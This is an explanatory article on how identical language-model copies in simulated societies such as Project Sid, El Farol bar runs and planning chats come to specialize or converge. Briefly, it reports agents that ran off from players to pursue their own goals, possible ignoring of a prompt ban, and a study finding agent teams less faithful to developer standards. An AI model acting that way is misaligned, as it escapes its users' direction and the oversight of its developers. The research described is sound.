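# Emergent specialization and social conventions in simulated populations of one language model

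## How can copies of one language model come to behave differently?

Since 2023, researchers have built small simulated societies in which every inhabitant runs on a copy of the same large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They place the copies in a simulated village or a repeated game, let them act for many rounds, and record what the group does. In some simulations the copies specialize, which means they take on different jobs and keep them. In others they settle on a convention, a behaviour that everyone follows and expects others to follow, although a different one would have worked as well.

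This work began with *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which used ChatGPT to simulate a town of 25 agents. A hand-written paragraph set each agent's occupation, family and friends. Later experimenters removed these paragraphs to see whether differences would appear without them. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) started ten agents with no personalities or memories.

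### Copies, contexts and agents

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to compute which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next in a text. A copy is one running instance of the model. All copies have the same weights, and in these simulations the weights do not change during a run.

The copies differ in their context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describes a model as a function without memory, which takes a prompt, returns an answer and retains nothing for the next call. A simulated villager can therefore act on yesterday's events only if today's context includes a record of them.

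An agent is a copy of the model together with its prompt, its memory and the actions it can take. An ordinary computer program runs each agent in a loop. At each step, the program writes a description of the agent's surroundings, adds notes from earlier steps, and prompts the model to choose an action. It then carries out that action in the simulated world and includes the result in the next description.

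Takata and colleagues' experiment ran ten agents in a very simple loop on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. At each step, the model wrote an agent's message to any others within five squares, then summarized that agent's situation, then chose whether the agent would move to a neighbouring square or stay. The summary served as the agent's memory in the next step's prompt.

Park and colleagues built a more elaborate memory. Their program stored every observation as a dated sentence. Since the full record would not fit into the context, the program gave the model only the entries that scored highest on recency, importance and relevance to the current situation. Two or three times per simulated day, the model also drew general conclusions from recent entries, such as that a student named Klaus Mueller was dedicated to his research, and the program stored these too. Such a conclusion can keep an agent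 in a role because the program repeatedly includes it in later contexts as a fact about the agent.

### Where the first difference comes from

Two copies with the same weights and context compute the same probabilities for the next token, apart from tiny rounding errors. Any larger differences in how copies behave must come from random token sampling or from different contexts.

The model gives every possible token a score z, and the program picks a token at random with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, and as T approaches zero, the probability of picking the top-scoring token approaches 1. At temperature 0, two copies that read the same text should therefore write the same text.

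Copies of one language model often give different answers to the same request, even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 report by the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers differed because a server handles many requests at once, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. Changing the order can change how the sum is rounded, and when two tokens have nearly equal scores, that can change which one scores higher. When Horace He forced a fixed order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical.

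Copies can also behave differently because their contexts differ. Agents in a simulated world stand in different places, so the descriptions of their surroundings differ from the first step. Takata and colleagues gave ten agents a personality questionnaire at the start of a simulation, when the agents differed only in name and position. Eight gave identical answers to every question, and the other two differed on a few. Name and position may explain those differences, but random sampling could also have produced them.

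The order in which agents act also creates differences between them. The first agent to reach a field finds it full and the second finds it picked over, so their records of the visit differ. Messages add to these differences because some agents receive them and others do not. In Takata and colleagues' simulation, one agent put the hashtag "#cooperation" into a message at the first step. A neighbour took it up, and so did a third agent that joined the pair later, but agents out of range could not read it. Memory preserves differences but does not create them. A chance event that would otherwise be lost after one step stays in the context and affects every later choice.

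### Two agents over three steps

Suppose two agents, A and B, live in a village with a field and a pond. They have the same prompt, which asks them to help feed the village, and on the first morning they also have the same context.

1. The model gives "go to the field" a probability of 0.6 and "go to the pond" 0.4. The draw sends A to the field and B to the pond. So far this is luck, and a second draw could have reversed it.
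2. The world responds to what each agent did. A's program records that A harvested wheat and now has seeds. B's program records that B caught two fish and met a neighbour who asked for more. The agents now have different memories.
3. The next morning the model reads two different contexts. For A, with seeds in hand, the probability of going to the field might be 0.9. For B, with a neighbour waiting for fish, it might be 0.2. The difference no longer depends on luck, and each further day adds entries that point the same way.

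The numbers are invented, but researchers have recorded the same chain of events in real agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran software-writing agents repeatedly on the same tasks, for 60,000 runs in all. In one case, two runs of one model at temperature 0 had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The runs matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with a plan to search for a specific piece of code and the other with a plan to check the source code in general. The first run then searched a single file and the second a whole directory, so different results entered their contexts. The first run put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second found the right place and succeeded.

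That is a single case, chosen because it is vivid. A different word does not always lead to a different action, and how often it does depends heavily on the model. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) measured how often repeated runs of one model had taken different actions by the second step. This happened on 50.5% of tasks for a Llama model, but on only 4 to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Copies of a very consistent model may therefore start with few chance differences, so any divergence would have to come more from position, order and messages.

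### Two directions for a population

The software agents worked alone, so no interaction made their runs more different or more alike. In a population, each agent's result also depends on what the others do. Game theorists describe such situations with payoff tables. In each cell of the two tables below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The figures are again illustrative.

In the first case the village needs both grain and fish, and each agent gains by doing what the other leaves undone.

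| | B farms | B fishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A farms** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| **A fishes** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

In the second case, the agents trade, and a trade goes smoothly only if both agents use the same money. Shells and beads would work equally well as money.

| | B uses shells | B uses beads |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses shells** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses beads** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If A farms tomorrow with probability p, B can expect 1 + 2p from fishing and 3 − 2p from farming, so fishing is better for B when p is above one half. Even if A is only slightly more likely to farm than to fish, B has a reason to fish, and once B fishes more often, A has more reason to farm. The small difference grows until each agent has a role, a lasting pattern of behavior that distinguishes it from the other.

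The same calculation gives the opposite result for money. If A uses shells with probability p, B does better with shells whenever p is above one half. When A starts to favor one kind of money, B does better by favoring it too, so the difference between them disappears. Both end up using the same kind, and early chance events may decide which. Project Sid, a simulation in the video game Minecraft whose agents became farmers, miners and guards, is closer to the first table. The naming game, in which randomly paired agents score points by choosing the same name, is a clear case of the second.

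Identical copies of a language model are much better at choosing the same target than at dividing targets between them. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two copies had to clear eight targets in at most ten steps, choosing at the same moment and without messages. In the dividing version, a target counted only if exactly one agent chose it, and in the matching version, only if both did. At temperature 0, with prompts that did not distinguish the two agents, pairs finished the dividing version in 0.7% of episodes and the matching version in all of them.

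Copies of any model have trouble choosing different targets, partly for a mathematical reason. Two agents that draw independently from the same probabilities over eight targets will choose different ones at most 7/8 of the time. To clear all eight in the minimum of four steps, they must choose different targets at every step, with eight, six, four and then two left. The chance of that is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.27. When the task is to choose the same target, two copies can succeed every time by putting all their probability on one target.

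A stable difference between the agents divides work far better than randomness alone, but only if the difference bears on the choice they face. When Yuan and colleagues labelled one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower", success in the dividing version rose from 0.7% to 100%. The prompt for that result told the agents to work out a division of labour from the scene and take the part that fitted their label. Without such instructions, the same labels had no effect at temperature 0, and no pair finished.

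A difference between copies can also do harm when the task is to match. With a plain prompt and some randomness, pairs that saw the targets in the same order succeeded at dividing in 40.7% of episodes and at matching in 96.7%. When one agent saw the list in reverse, success at dividing rose to 94.7% and success at matching fell to zero, apparently because each agent went for the top of its own list. Ten steps are too few for anything like an occupation to form, so the experiment is much better evidence of how copies first separate than of whether they stay apart. Testing whether they stay apart requires agents with memory and a recurring task.

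### Different jobs or different aims?

By the third morning the farmer and the fisher behave differently, but both may be doing it to feed the village, so a difference in behaviour between copies may not mean a difference in aims. An aim here is something an agent pursues for its own sake. It would show in what the agent chooses when its role and the common goal conflict, for instance when the village has more grain than it can eat and nobody to mend the roofs. A farmer who keeps farming then might have acquired an aim of its own, or might only be repeating what fills its memory, and a good test would have to distinguish the two.

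Copies can have different goals if someone writes different goals into their prompts. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, raises the question of whether two instances of Claude would cooperate or compete if one were instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other were instructed that the flight should go to Copenhagen. It is harder to explain how agents come to behave differently when every prompt contains the same goal. *OpenLife* (2026) examines whether agents living on the open internet become individuals or remain interchangeable instances of one model. Its evidence that they differentiate includes a measure of how easily one can tell them apart by their writing, though two agents could score high on that measure and still have the same goal.

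An organization that uses many copies of one model can learn a good deal about all of them by checking what one pursues, provided the copies differ only in the work they do. If their aims also differ, the organization would have to check the copy in each role separately, and a shared instruction might not keep them working toward the same goal. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) gives some reason for concern. It compared teams of agents in different roles with single agents on the same model, and found that the teams got more done but followed the developer's published standards of behaviour less closely.

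## What did Project Sid's identical villagers do?

In 2024 the company Altera put 30 agents with the same instructions into one village in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials, crafting tools and building. Within 20 minutes the agents had become farmers, miners, guards and explorers, and most stayed in one job. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes this experiment and others on taxes and religion, but this is the only one in which all the agents in a society started out alike.

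All 30 agents had the same two traits. They were independent, preferring to work alone, and expressive, letting others know what they were doing. They remembered the same five places: a village square with a market and town hall, farmland, an oak forest, a cave with coal, iron and diamonds, and a pasture with sheep and pigs. Altera gave every agent the same "community goal", to survive with the other players and create an efficient village, but gave none an occupation. It ran the village three times, for 20 minutes each, or one full day and night in the game.

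A model that reads about the remembered field, forest, mine and pasture can easily think of farming, woodcutting, mining and herding as jobs. In the sample configuration that Altera published, the agent starts about 40 blocks from the farmland, 90 from the forest, 110 from the cave and 250 from the pasture, so farming is the nearest work. The configuration does not determine which agent will do which job.

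### Inside one agent

Takata and colleagues' agents went through one short series of prompts at each step. Altera's agents use a more complex design, PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration), in which ten modules run concurrently. Each module is a program with one task, such as remembering, planning or speaking. Many modules send their own prompts to the language model, and all of them read and update a shared record of the agent's state. Because the modules run concurrently, an agent can react to a threat without first finishing a plan. Robert Yang, Altera's chief executive, told Mitchell (2025, *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*) that the modules are essentially language models in different roles, and that they can work together because they all communicate in ordinary language.

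Separate modules can contradict each other. In an example from Ahn and colleagues, an agent named Bob asks another agent, Abby, for a pickaxe. Abby's speech module generates a reply agreeing to the request, but its action module sends Abby exploring instead. Bob might then try to mine with a pickaxe it does not have.

PIANO addresses this with a central module, the cognitive controller. The controller receives a filtered part of the shared record and makes the main decisions, which guide both the speech and action modules. The designers can also use the filter to shape an agent's character. For example, ensuring that social information always reaches the controller makes the agent more sociable. Yang described a similar device to Mitchell: a number that rises with time and falls whenever a language model judges that something interesting has happened. When the number passes a threshold, the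 controller receives a message that the agent feels bored. So an apparent drive in one of Altera's agents may be a variable that its designers added.

Roles depend mainly on two other modules. The social awareness module keeps summaries of the other agents, including their current actions and apparent goals. The goal generation module uses these summaries to write the agent's subgoal, an objective that serves a further goal. Altera calls these subgoals "social goals".

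Altera tested social awareness separately. In one experiment, a chef with limited food gave most of it to the characters who seemed to value the chef most. In another, 50 agents with different personalities lived together for over four hours, and the researchers compared others' opinions of each agent with how likeable its written traits were. For agents known to at least five others, those opinions rose by 0.37 points for each extra point of likeability, compared with 0.16 without the social modules. The modules improved what agents knew about one another, but agents without them still learned something.

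Agents also need enough skill to do a job once they have chosen it. Altera placed 25 agents too far apart to meet and told them all to explore and gather items. In half an hour, they each collected 17 different items on average. Some found fewer than five and the best found 30 to 40, mainly because some had started in richer places. In a longer test, 49 agents together found about 320 of the game's roughly 1,000 items in four hours. Agents needed OpenAI's GPT-4o to do this well, and older models fell short.

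### From subgoals to roles

Every 5 to 10 seconds, the goal generation module sends the model a prompt with the agent's name, the community goal, the two traits, the summaries of what others are doing, and the current subgoal. The model outputs one sentence, which either repeats the current subgoal or states a new one. This sentence helps determine the agent's next intention, which other modules turn into actions such as digging or crafting. Other agents update their summaries of the agent based on what it does and says, and these summaries go into their own next prompts.

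Suppose an agent named Loyd starts to farm and tells the others. A neighbour's next prompt mentions Loyd's farming, and the model may suggest mining to the neighbour because the village already has a farmer. Loyd's next prompt mentions a miner, which gives Loyd another reason to keep farming. This is the same feedback as in the earlier grain and fish example.

An agent goes through this loop 120 to 240 times in 20 minutes, but it never has to name its role. The roles in the results are labels that GPT-4o assigned after each run, inferring one from each set of five consecutive subgoals. A set covers only 25 to 50 seconds. Each new set drops the oldest subgoal and adds the next, so neighbouring sets share four of their five subgoals. Some of the continuity from one label to the next therefore comes from the method, but an overlap of less than a minute cannot explain a role that lasts for most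 of a run.

In the published examples, an agent's subgoals could be repetitive. One farmer had five, all worded almost identically, to focus on farming so that the village had a stable food supply. An agent that kept repeating a plan for an automated farm got the label "engineer", and one that wanted rare materials for the village museum became an "explorer". Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the engineer could equally count as a farmer and the explorer as a curator. Another agent switched from farming and breeding animals to gathering wood, stone and iron, and kept the new subgoal.

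### The roles and the work

The villages had miners, guards and blacksmiths as well as farmers, engineers and explorers. Agents in the same village took different roles, and most kept theirs over time.

Ahn and colleagues also compared the agents' roles with their actions, since an agent could write about fishing every few seconds and never fish. Fishers crafted fishing rods and boats, farmers gathered seeds and prepared the soil, artists picked flowers, and guards crafted fences. Most actions were largely exclusive to one role. This is better evidence of specialization than the role labels alone, which a language model inferred from the agents' stated plans.

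However, the comparison shows relative frequencies. The researchers rescaled the counts within each role and across roles so that both very common and very rare actions would be visible. An action that only fishers perform looks exclusive to them whether they did it three times or 300 times. The results show that the roles differ in their typical actions, but not how much time agents spent on work that fits their role.

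In an ablation, Altera removed the social awareness module and ran the same village again. The agents no longer specialized. Their roles changed from moment to moment, and the village had less variety overall. Information about other agents therefore mattered a great deal, but how it worked is unclear from this result. The agents may have looked for jobs that nobody else was doing, or they may have diverged simply because each one read different text about its neighbours. Giving agents summaries from another village could separate these explanations, because it would vary their contexts without telling them which jobs their own village lacked.

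Altera also ran a martial and an artistic village, which differed from the normal one only in the community goal, a sentence in every agent's prompt. Agents in the martial village were told to create a military society with advanced technology and strong defenses, and those in the artistic village were told to create a village with thriving culture, architecture and art. Scouts and strategists appeared only in the martial village, and curators and collectors only in the artistic one. Changing the goal thus changed the range of jobs, as one would expect if the agents derived their roles from it.

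### What the prompt fixed and what it left open

Ahn and colleagues set three criteria for specialization. Agents should choose their roles and move between them on their own, the roles should emerge from interaction and experience "without explicit direction or constraints", and the roles should show in the agents' behavior. The agents' actions fit the third criterion well. The prompt for the subgoals, printed in the report's appendix, makes it harder to accept that the agents had no direction or constraints.

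The prompt introduces the community goal with the words "Your goal is" and then tells the model to find a subgoal "aligned with your goal". A farmer who farms so that the village can eat is following that instruction. Altera put the goal back into the context every few seconds, so the experiment cannot show that copies with different jobs keep a common purpose without being reminded of it.

Altera had a practical reason to limit how strongly agents pursued their own goals. *What is Project Sid?* reports that agents made the fastest technological progress when they talked little and followed their goals single-mindedly, but such agents failed at collaborative tasks that required them to adjust their goals. In one scenario, a queen gave tasks to managers, who passed them on to workers. If a single agent communicated badly, the group's actions drifted further and further from the original goal.

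The prompt also favours lasting roles, because it tells the model to keep the same subgoal unless the agent has none or has already accomplished it. An agent that sets out to ensure a stable food supply never finishes, so the rule keeps it farming, whereas one that sets out to craft a pickaxe will soon have one and must choose again. The published farmer, engineer and explorer all have open-ended subgoals, like the food supply.

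The instruction was probably not enough to make roles last, though. The agents without social awareness also wrote subgoals, presumably with the same prompt, and their roles did not persist. Perhaps they chose short tasks that they soon finished, or lost track of what they had been doing. Altera's ablation removed only the social module. A run that kept the module and removed the instruction would have shown how much each contributed.

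Two parts of the context encourage an agent to choose something that others are not doing, although the prompt contains no instruction to do so. The summaries of other agents appear just before the request for a subgoal, and the shared traits make agents announce their work and prefer to work alone. An agent that prefers to work alone and reads that three neighbours are farming has a reason to do something else.

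The prompt tells each agent in capital letters that it "CANNOT BUILD" and must not choose to be a builder, probably because the agents built poorly, being unable to see the world or reason well about space. Yet Ahn and colleagues report that builders, like guards, crafted fences. Either some agents ignored the ban, or GPT-4o labelled agents as builders because their subgoals involved fences or materials for shelter. In both cases, the ban directly constrains the choice of role, and the researchers' own criterion excludes such constraints.

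Still, Altera did not assign farming to Loyd or mining to a neighbour, and its instructions did not set the number of farmers or list guards and fishers as options. The agents started with the same traits, memories and goal, so who took which role must have depended on chance and on small differences such as names and exact positions.

### Measuring specialization

Ahn and colleagues summarize the mix of roles in a village with a measure called entropy. If p is the share of agents in a given role, the role entropy is

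H(R) = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over all roles and the result is in bits. Entropy is zero when all agents have the same role, and it rises as they spread more evenly over more roles. If 30 agents fill ten roles with three agents each, every share is 1/10 and the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If 24 agents farm and six mine, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits.

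The result depends on how finely one divides the roles. Suppose GPT-4o labels 12 of the 24 farmers as engineers because their subgoals mention automated farms. The village now has 12 farmers, 12 engineers and six miners, and its entropy has risen from 0.72 to 1.52 bits, although no agent has changed its work. This matters less when one compares villages that the same model labelled in the same way, as Altera did.

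Entropy also doesn't measure whether agents keep their roles. If a village always had three agents in each of ten roles, its entropy would be 3.32 bits whether the agents constantly switched roles or never did, but they would be specialists only if they kept their roles.

Mutual information between agent and role captures the difference. It measures how much one learns about a role by knowing which agent holds it:

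I(A;R) = H(R) − H(R|A).

Here H(R|A) is the uncertainty about the role that remains once the agent is known. It equals the entropy of each agent's roles over the run, averaged over the agents. The table compares three imaginary villages, each with three agents in each of ten roles at all times.

| What each agent does | Role entropy H(R) | Remaining uncertainty H(R\|A) | Mutual information I(A;R) |
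|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps one role throughout | 3.32 bits | 0 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Divides its time equally between two roles | 3.32 bits | 1 bit | 2.32 bits |
| Divides its time equally among all ten roles | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits | 0 bits |

Biologists use similar measures to study animals. *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*, a study of wasp colonies, recorded whether each wasp brought back fluid, pulp or flesh. It then calculated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a wasp's identity predicted its task and how well the task predicted which wasp did it.

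Mutual information ignores how often an agent switches tasks. An agent that farms for ten minutes and then mines for ten minutes gets the same score as one that switches between farming and mining every few seconds. *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* distinguishes these cases in simulated colonies of workers by comparing how often a worker repeats its previous task with how often this would happen by chance. An agent that restates its subgoal 120 times and changes role once repeats its role more than 99% of the time, compared with about half the time if it picked one of its two roles at random each time.

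Both measures require sets of subgoals that do not overlap, since neighbouring sets that share four sentences will usually get the same label. They also require many observations of each agent. With only one observation per agent, an agent's identity perfectly predicts its role in the data, so the mutual information equals the entropy even if the roles are random.

Ahn and colleagues report entropy for the normal, martial and artistic villages and for the village without social awareness. To show whether roles persisted, they rely on charts of each agent's role over time. The charts support the claim that roles mostly lasted in the normal village and did not last without social awareness. But they report no figure for how strongly an agent's identity predicted its role, which is needed to compare Altera's villages with those of other researchers.

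### Taxes, memes and religion

The agents in Altera's other experiments on societies started out different, so those experiments show how agents with assigned characters influence one another but cannot show how identical agents diverge.

In the tax experiment, 25 ordinary agents, or constituents, lived under a constitution that required them to pay 20% of their possessions into community chests. Each constituent already had an occupation. Axel, for example, was a builder who started with planks, logs and stone. Three more agents were influencers who argued for or against taxes, and one agent managed elections. Every two minutes, the constituents had 20 seconds to pay. The first five tax seasons ran under the original constitution and the next five under an amended one. To amend the constitution, the election manager turned the agents' comments into proposals and the constituents voted on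 them.

The constituents paid roughly 20% in tax at first, although no agent had the job of enforcing the law. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the vote lowered the rate to between 5 and 10%, and average payments fell to 9%. Payments rose when the influencers favoured taxes. Altera ran each condition four times. When it froze the constitution, payments stayed the same whatever the influencers said, so they changed what agents paid mainly by changing the law. When it removed the social, goal and grounding modules, payments rose under both kinds of influencers.

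It is doubtful that the village arrived at its new tax rate independently. The sample prompt for an anti-tax influencer contains the opinion that the rate should be around 5 to 10%, the same range as in the new constitution. Yang told Mitchell that the agents follow laws because the language model has the common sense that one should, and that Altera also prompts them to be pro-social. The experiment is good evidence that agents can pass on an opinion and then obey the resulting rule, but Altera supplied the opinion and the voting procedure.

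The largest experiment that Altera analysed had 500 agents in six towns and the surrounding countryside. Altera ran it once, for two and a half hours. A language model had written a different personality for every agent except 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion. Altera placed all 20 priests in one town and prompted them to convert as many agents as possible.

Ahn and colleagues counted an agent as a direct convert once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it had said only "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both groups were still growing after two hours, and the religion reached other towns as priests and converts travelled. The count shows that the words spread, but is a weak measure of belief, because an agent that rejected a priest by saying it was not a Pastafarian would still count as a convert, and no convert could lose that status.

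The same run produced differences between towns that Altera had not assigned. Agents in Woodhaven often talked about the environment, while pranks were popular in Clearwater. The researchers tracked these topics, which they called "memes", and found fewer per agent in the countryside than in the towns. They suggest that ideas need a certain population density to spread. But this was a single run with random personalities, so a town's favourite topic could also reflect which agents happened to start there.

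Yang told Mitchell about a stranger episode from one of the daily test runs. Some agents could not find a few villagers and told the mayor they were missing. The mayor organized a search party, and the mayor's son, a recent convert, combined it with a pasta party at which agents planted torches to guide the lost villagers home. Yang called this "completely emergent". Altera had told the mayor to run the town and the priest to spread the religion, but no prompt mentioned torches or a search. Yang also said that repeated runs turn out quite differently, so one episode is not enough to estimate how often such cooperation occurs.

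Altera measured Project Sid's division of labour in villages of 30 agents, though popular accounts often describe the project as a society of 1,000. BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*, for example, says the thousand agents divided up farming, building and trading. Altera did run more than 1,000 agents at once, but they overloaded the Minecraft server and some stopped responding from time to time, so the researchers analysed the run with 500 instead.

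### Limitations and later work

Ahn and colleagues name three main limitations. The agents had no vision and little spatial reasoning, so they were bad at finding their way and at building together. They also lacked strong innate drives such as survival, curiosity and community, which the researchers think a society needs in order to develop. The underlying models were trained on human writing, so the simulations cannot show how agents would invent democracy, money or communication from nothing. The same applies to jobs, because the training text already describes many villages with farmers, guards and blacksmiths.

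The experiment would be hard to repeat exactly because Altera's GitHub repository for *Project Sid* (2024) contained the report, a short description and an image, but neither the agents' code nor the records of the runs. Researchers could run a similar experiment using the published prompt and configuration, but they would have to rebuild PIANO's other modules from their descriptions.

In February 2025 Yang told Mitchell that Altera would continue in the direction of Project Sid and planned a simulated town in Roblox, another game platform. According to its investor Prosus (2025), by August the company had become Fundamental Research Labs and was selling a desktop assistant and an agent for Excel spreadsheets. Fundamental Research Labs (2026) now describes its work as AI for investors. It does not appear to have published a replication of the specialization experiment.

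One reason for the change was that players who tried the Minecraft agents found them too independent. Yang told BBC Science Focus that an agent would say it wanted to do its own thing, then run away. Altera had designed its agents to act like people and pursue long-term goals, so their prompts may have encouraged this apparent independence.

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the closest later work in Minecraft. Four copies of one model had a shared goal, to defeat the game's final monster, and instructions to decide for themselves how to share the work. Ten minutes in, one agent proposed a division of labour in the chat, a second answered with a different plan, and the four soon settled into separate roles. They won after 27 hours. This was a single run with a different model, and the agents openly discussed who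 should do what, so it does not test whether Altera's result would hold up.

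## When do identical agents divide up roles, and when do they stay alike?

Project Sid's villagers took up different jobs and mostly kept them. In other experiments, copies of one model behaved almost identically, or divided up the work for a single task and then started afresh. Researchers gave the agents in these experiments very different starting conditions and measured different things, from personality test answers to the number of apples each agent ate.

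### Personalities in an empty field

In 2024, Takata and colleagues studied ten agents that had no goal and no memories, in a field that contained nothing but the agents. They ran on the smallest chat version of Llama 2, a model with about 7 billion weights that Meta released in 2023. The agents took the Myers-Briggs personality test before the first step and again after the hundredth. Each of its 93 questions offers two answers, and the totals give a person a four-letter type, with one letter from each of four scales: extraverted or introverted (E or I), sensing or intuitive (S or N), thinking or feeling (T or F), and judging or perceiving (J or P).

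At the start, nine agents were INFJ and one was INTJ. After 100 steps there were five types, with four ISTJ agents, three ENTJ, and one each of ESFJ, ESTJ and ISFJ. Takata and colleagues suggest that the agents may have taken on different roles in the group, since descriptions of ENTJ emphasize leadership and those of ISTJ emphasize loyalty and order.

This is weak evidence that the agents became individuals, and even weaker evidence that they took on roles. Their scores on the first three scales were close to 50%, so a few different answers on each could turn an INFJ into an ESTJ. By the end of the run, each agent also had a different memory in its prompt, and incidental words in that memory may affect how a small model chooses between two vague descriptions of itself. The questionnaire also doesn't measure whether an ENTJ agent led anyone.

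No agent kept its original type, and most changed in the same direction. All ten had been N and seven ended up as S, while nine had been F and eight ended up as T. They may have changed in similar ways because their memories had all filled with exploring and making plans.

The five types come from a single run. Takata and colleagues also ran the simulation ten times at each of several message ranges. ENTJ was the most common type at every range, although ISTJ was the most common in the single run. More types appeared when agents could exchange messages than when no messages got through. This comparison is better evidence than the single run that interaction mattered, but it relies on the same questionnaire.

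The agents shared some habits but differed locally. As a group they mostly moved up or right and rarely down or left. Those that had met others often stayed where they were, while those that had met nobody usually kept moving. Neighbours also invented things that were not in the field, such as caves and trees, and repeated one another's inventions. By step 100, agents had divided up a task that existed only in their messages. One agent's memory described an alliance in search of hidden treasure, in which that agent would investigate a pattern in the trees while another studied a design near the centre of the field.

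### A bar that fills up

Agents have more reason to differ when they all lose by doing the same thing. A well-known example is the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. A night at the bar is pleasant if fewer than 60% of the regulars come and unpleasant otherwise, and everyone decides without knowing what the others will do. Any forecast that everyone acts on will be wrong. If they all expect an empty bar, for example, they will all go and find it full. One solution is for some people always to go and the rest always to stay home.

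In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 GPT-4o agents around a bar on a grid and let them act for 1,000 steps. The bar became uncomfortable once it held 12 agents. Only agents inside learned whether it was comfortable. The prompt described the bar but set no task and offered no reward for visiting it.

In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above 12, which left the bar crowded but some agents still outside. Agents inside chose to stay where they were on 76.5% of steps when the bar was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded. Agents outside chose to stay where they were on 39.0% of steps when the bar was comfortable and 81.2% when it was crowded, which Takata and colleagues interpret as waiting for room. However, agents outside received no report on crowding and could not exchange messages with agents inside,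 so the increase may partly reflect which agents were still outside once the bar had filled.

Most of the differences between agents depended on where they were. Agents invited others while walking to the bar, wrote about waiting when they stood outside in a group, and expressed excitement once inside. The same agent produced all three kinds of message at different steps. Agent 18 repeatedly left the crowded bar and announced that it was making room for others. The researchers describe this as an altruistic role that nobody had programmed, but the evidence is anecdotal because it comes from one agent.

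An agent's history also predicted what it did next. When the bar first became crowded, the agents that stayed had been inside significantly longer than those that left within 50 steps. Their long visits may have filled their memories with reasons to stay. A simpler explanation is that recent arrivals were still near the edge, where a single step would take them outside.

Copies can do much worse when they all reason from the same information. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents competed for one or two places without communicating. Agents scored a point for going when there was room or staying away when there was not, and lost one otherwise. Smaller models exceeded the capacity in 53.8% of rounds and larger ones in 72.5%, although the two sets of runs also differed in other ways. Three agents competing for one place would have exceeded the capacity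 in only 25.9% of rounds if each had gone at random with a probability of one third.

Mori and Johnson explain that agents with similar reasoning draw the same conclusion from the same attendance record, so they all go or all stay away. They also sorted the 154 agents in their runs into aggressive, conservative and opportunistic types. But they had prompted the agents with different personalities, such as cautious or contrarian, so these types are not evidence that identical agents divide up roles.

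### Copies that stayed alike

Few studies directly compare groups of copies of one model with groups of different models. One that does, *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026), asked groups of agents to plan a food delivery app in a shared chat, with €50,000 and three months to build it. Each agent's prompt contained only its own name, such as Agent-A, and the names of the others. Some groups consisted of eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B and others of seven different models, with 21 runs of each.

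Two further language models marked every message for five behaviours: writing fewer than 15 words without substance, commenting on the conversation, giving a task to a named agent, naming at least two technologies, and agreeing with a named agent. An agent's behaviour profile is a list of five numbers that records how much it showed each behaviour. Cosine similarity compares two profiles a and b:

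cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²).

The similarity is 1 if the two profiles have the same proportions and 0 if the agents have no behaviour in common. Suppose agent A gives out tasks in 40% of its messages and agrees with others in 10%, while agent B gives out tasks in 10% and agrees in 40%. Their similarity is 0.08 / 0.17, or 0.47. An agent that gives out tasks in 4% of its messages and agrees in 1% would have a similarity of 1 with A, because how often agents show these behaviours overall doesn't affect the measure.

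The average similarity was 0.85 among the copies and 0.56 among the different models. Even the small differences between copies may be due to chance, because an agent wrote only about 11 messages in a run. If all agents had the same underlying rates for the five behaviours, say 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10%, a rough calculation gives an average similarity of only about 0.8 for profiles based on 11 messages each. So if El Kandoussi compared profiles within each run, as the statistics suggest, a similarity of 0.85 could arise without any lasting differences between the copies.

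Most of the evidence suggests that the mixed groups varied more because each model brought its own habits, rather than because agents developed roles there. All five behaviours differed reliably between models across the 21 runs. If chance events had given a model one role in one run and another in the next, these differences would have tended to average out. Kimi K2 stood out for its short, empty messages and its comments on the conversation.

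El Kandoussi argues that the differences arose from interaction, because agents working alone showed any of the five behaviours in only 4.2% of their messages, compared with 64.3% in the mixed groups. But an agent working alone has nobody to agree with or delegate to, so it could have a habit of delegating without showing it.

The experiments with other prompts are harder to explain by habit alone. The mixed groups' similarity rose to 0.89 when El Kandoussi gave them an empty prompt and to 0.77 when the prompt used the models' real names, so the models' habits evidently depended on context. Still, none of these experiments shows copies taking up different roles.

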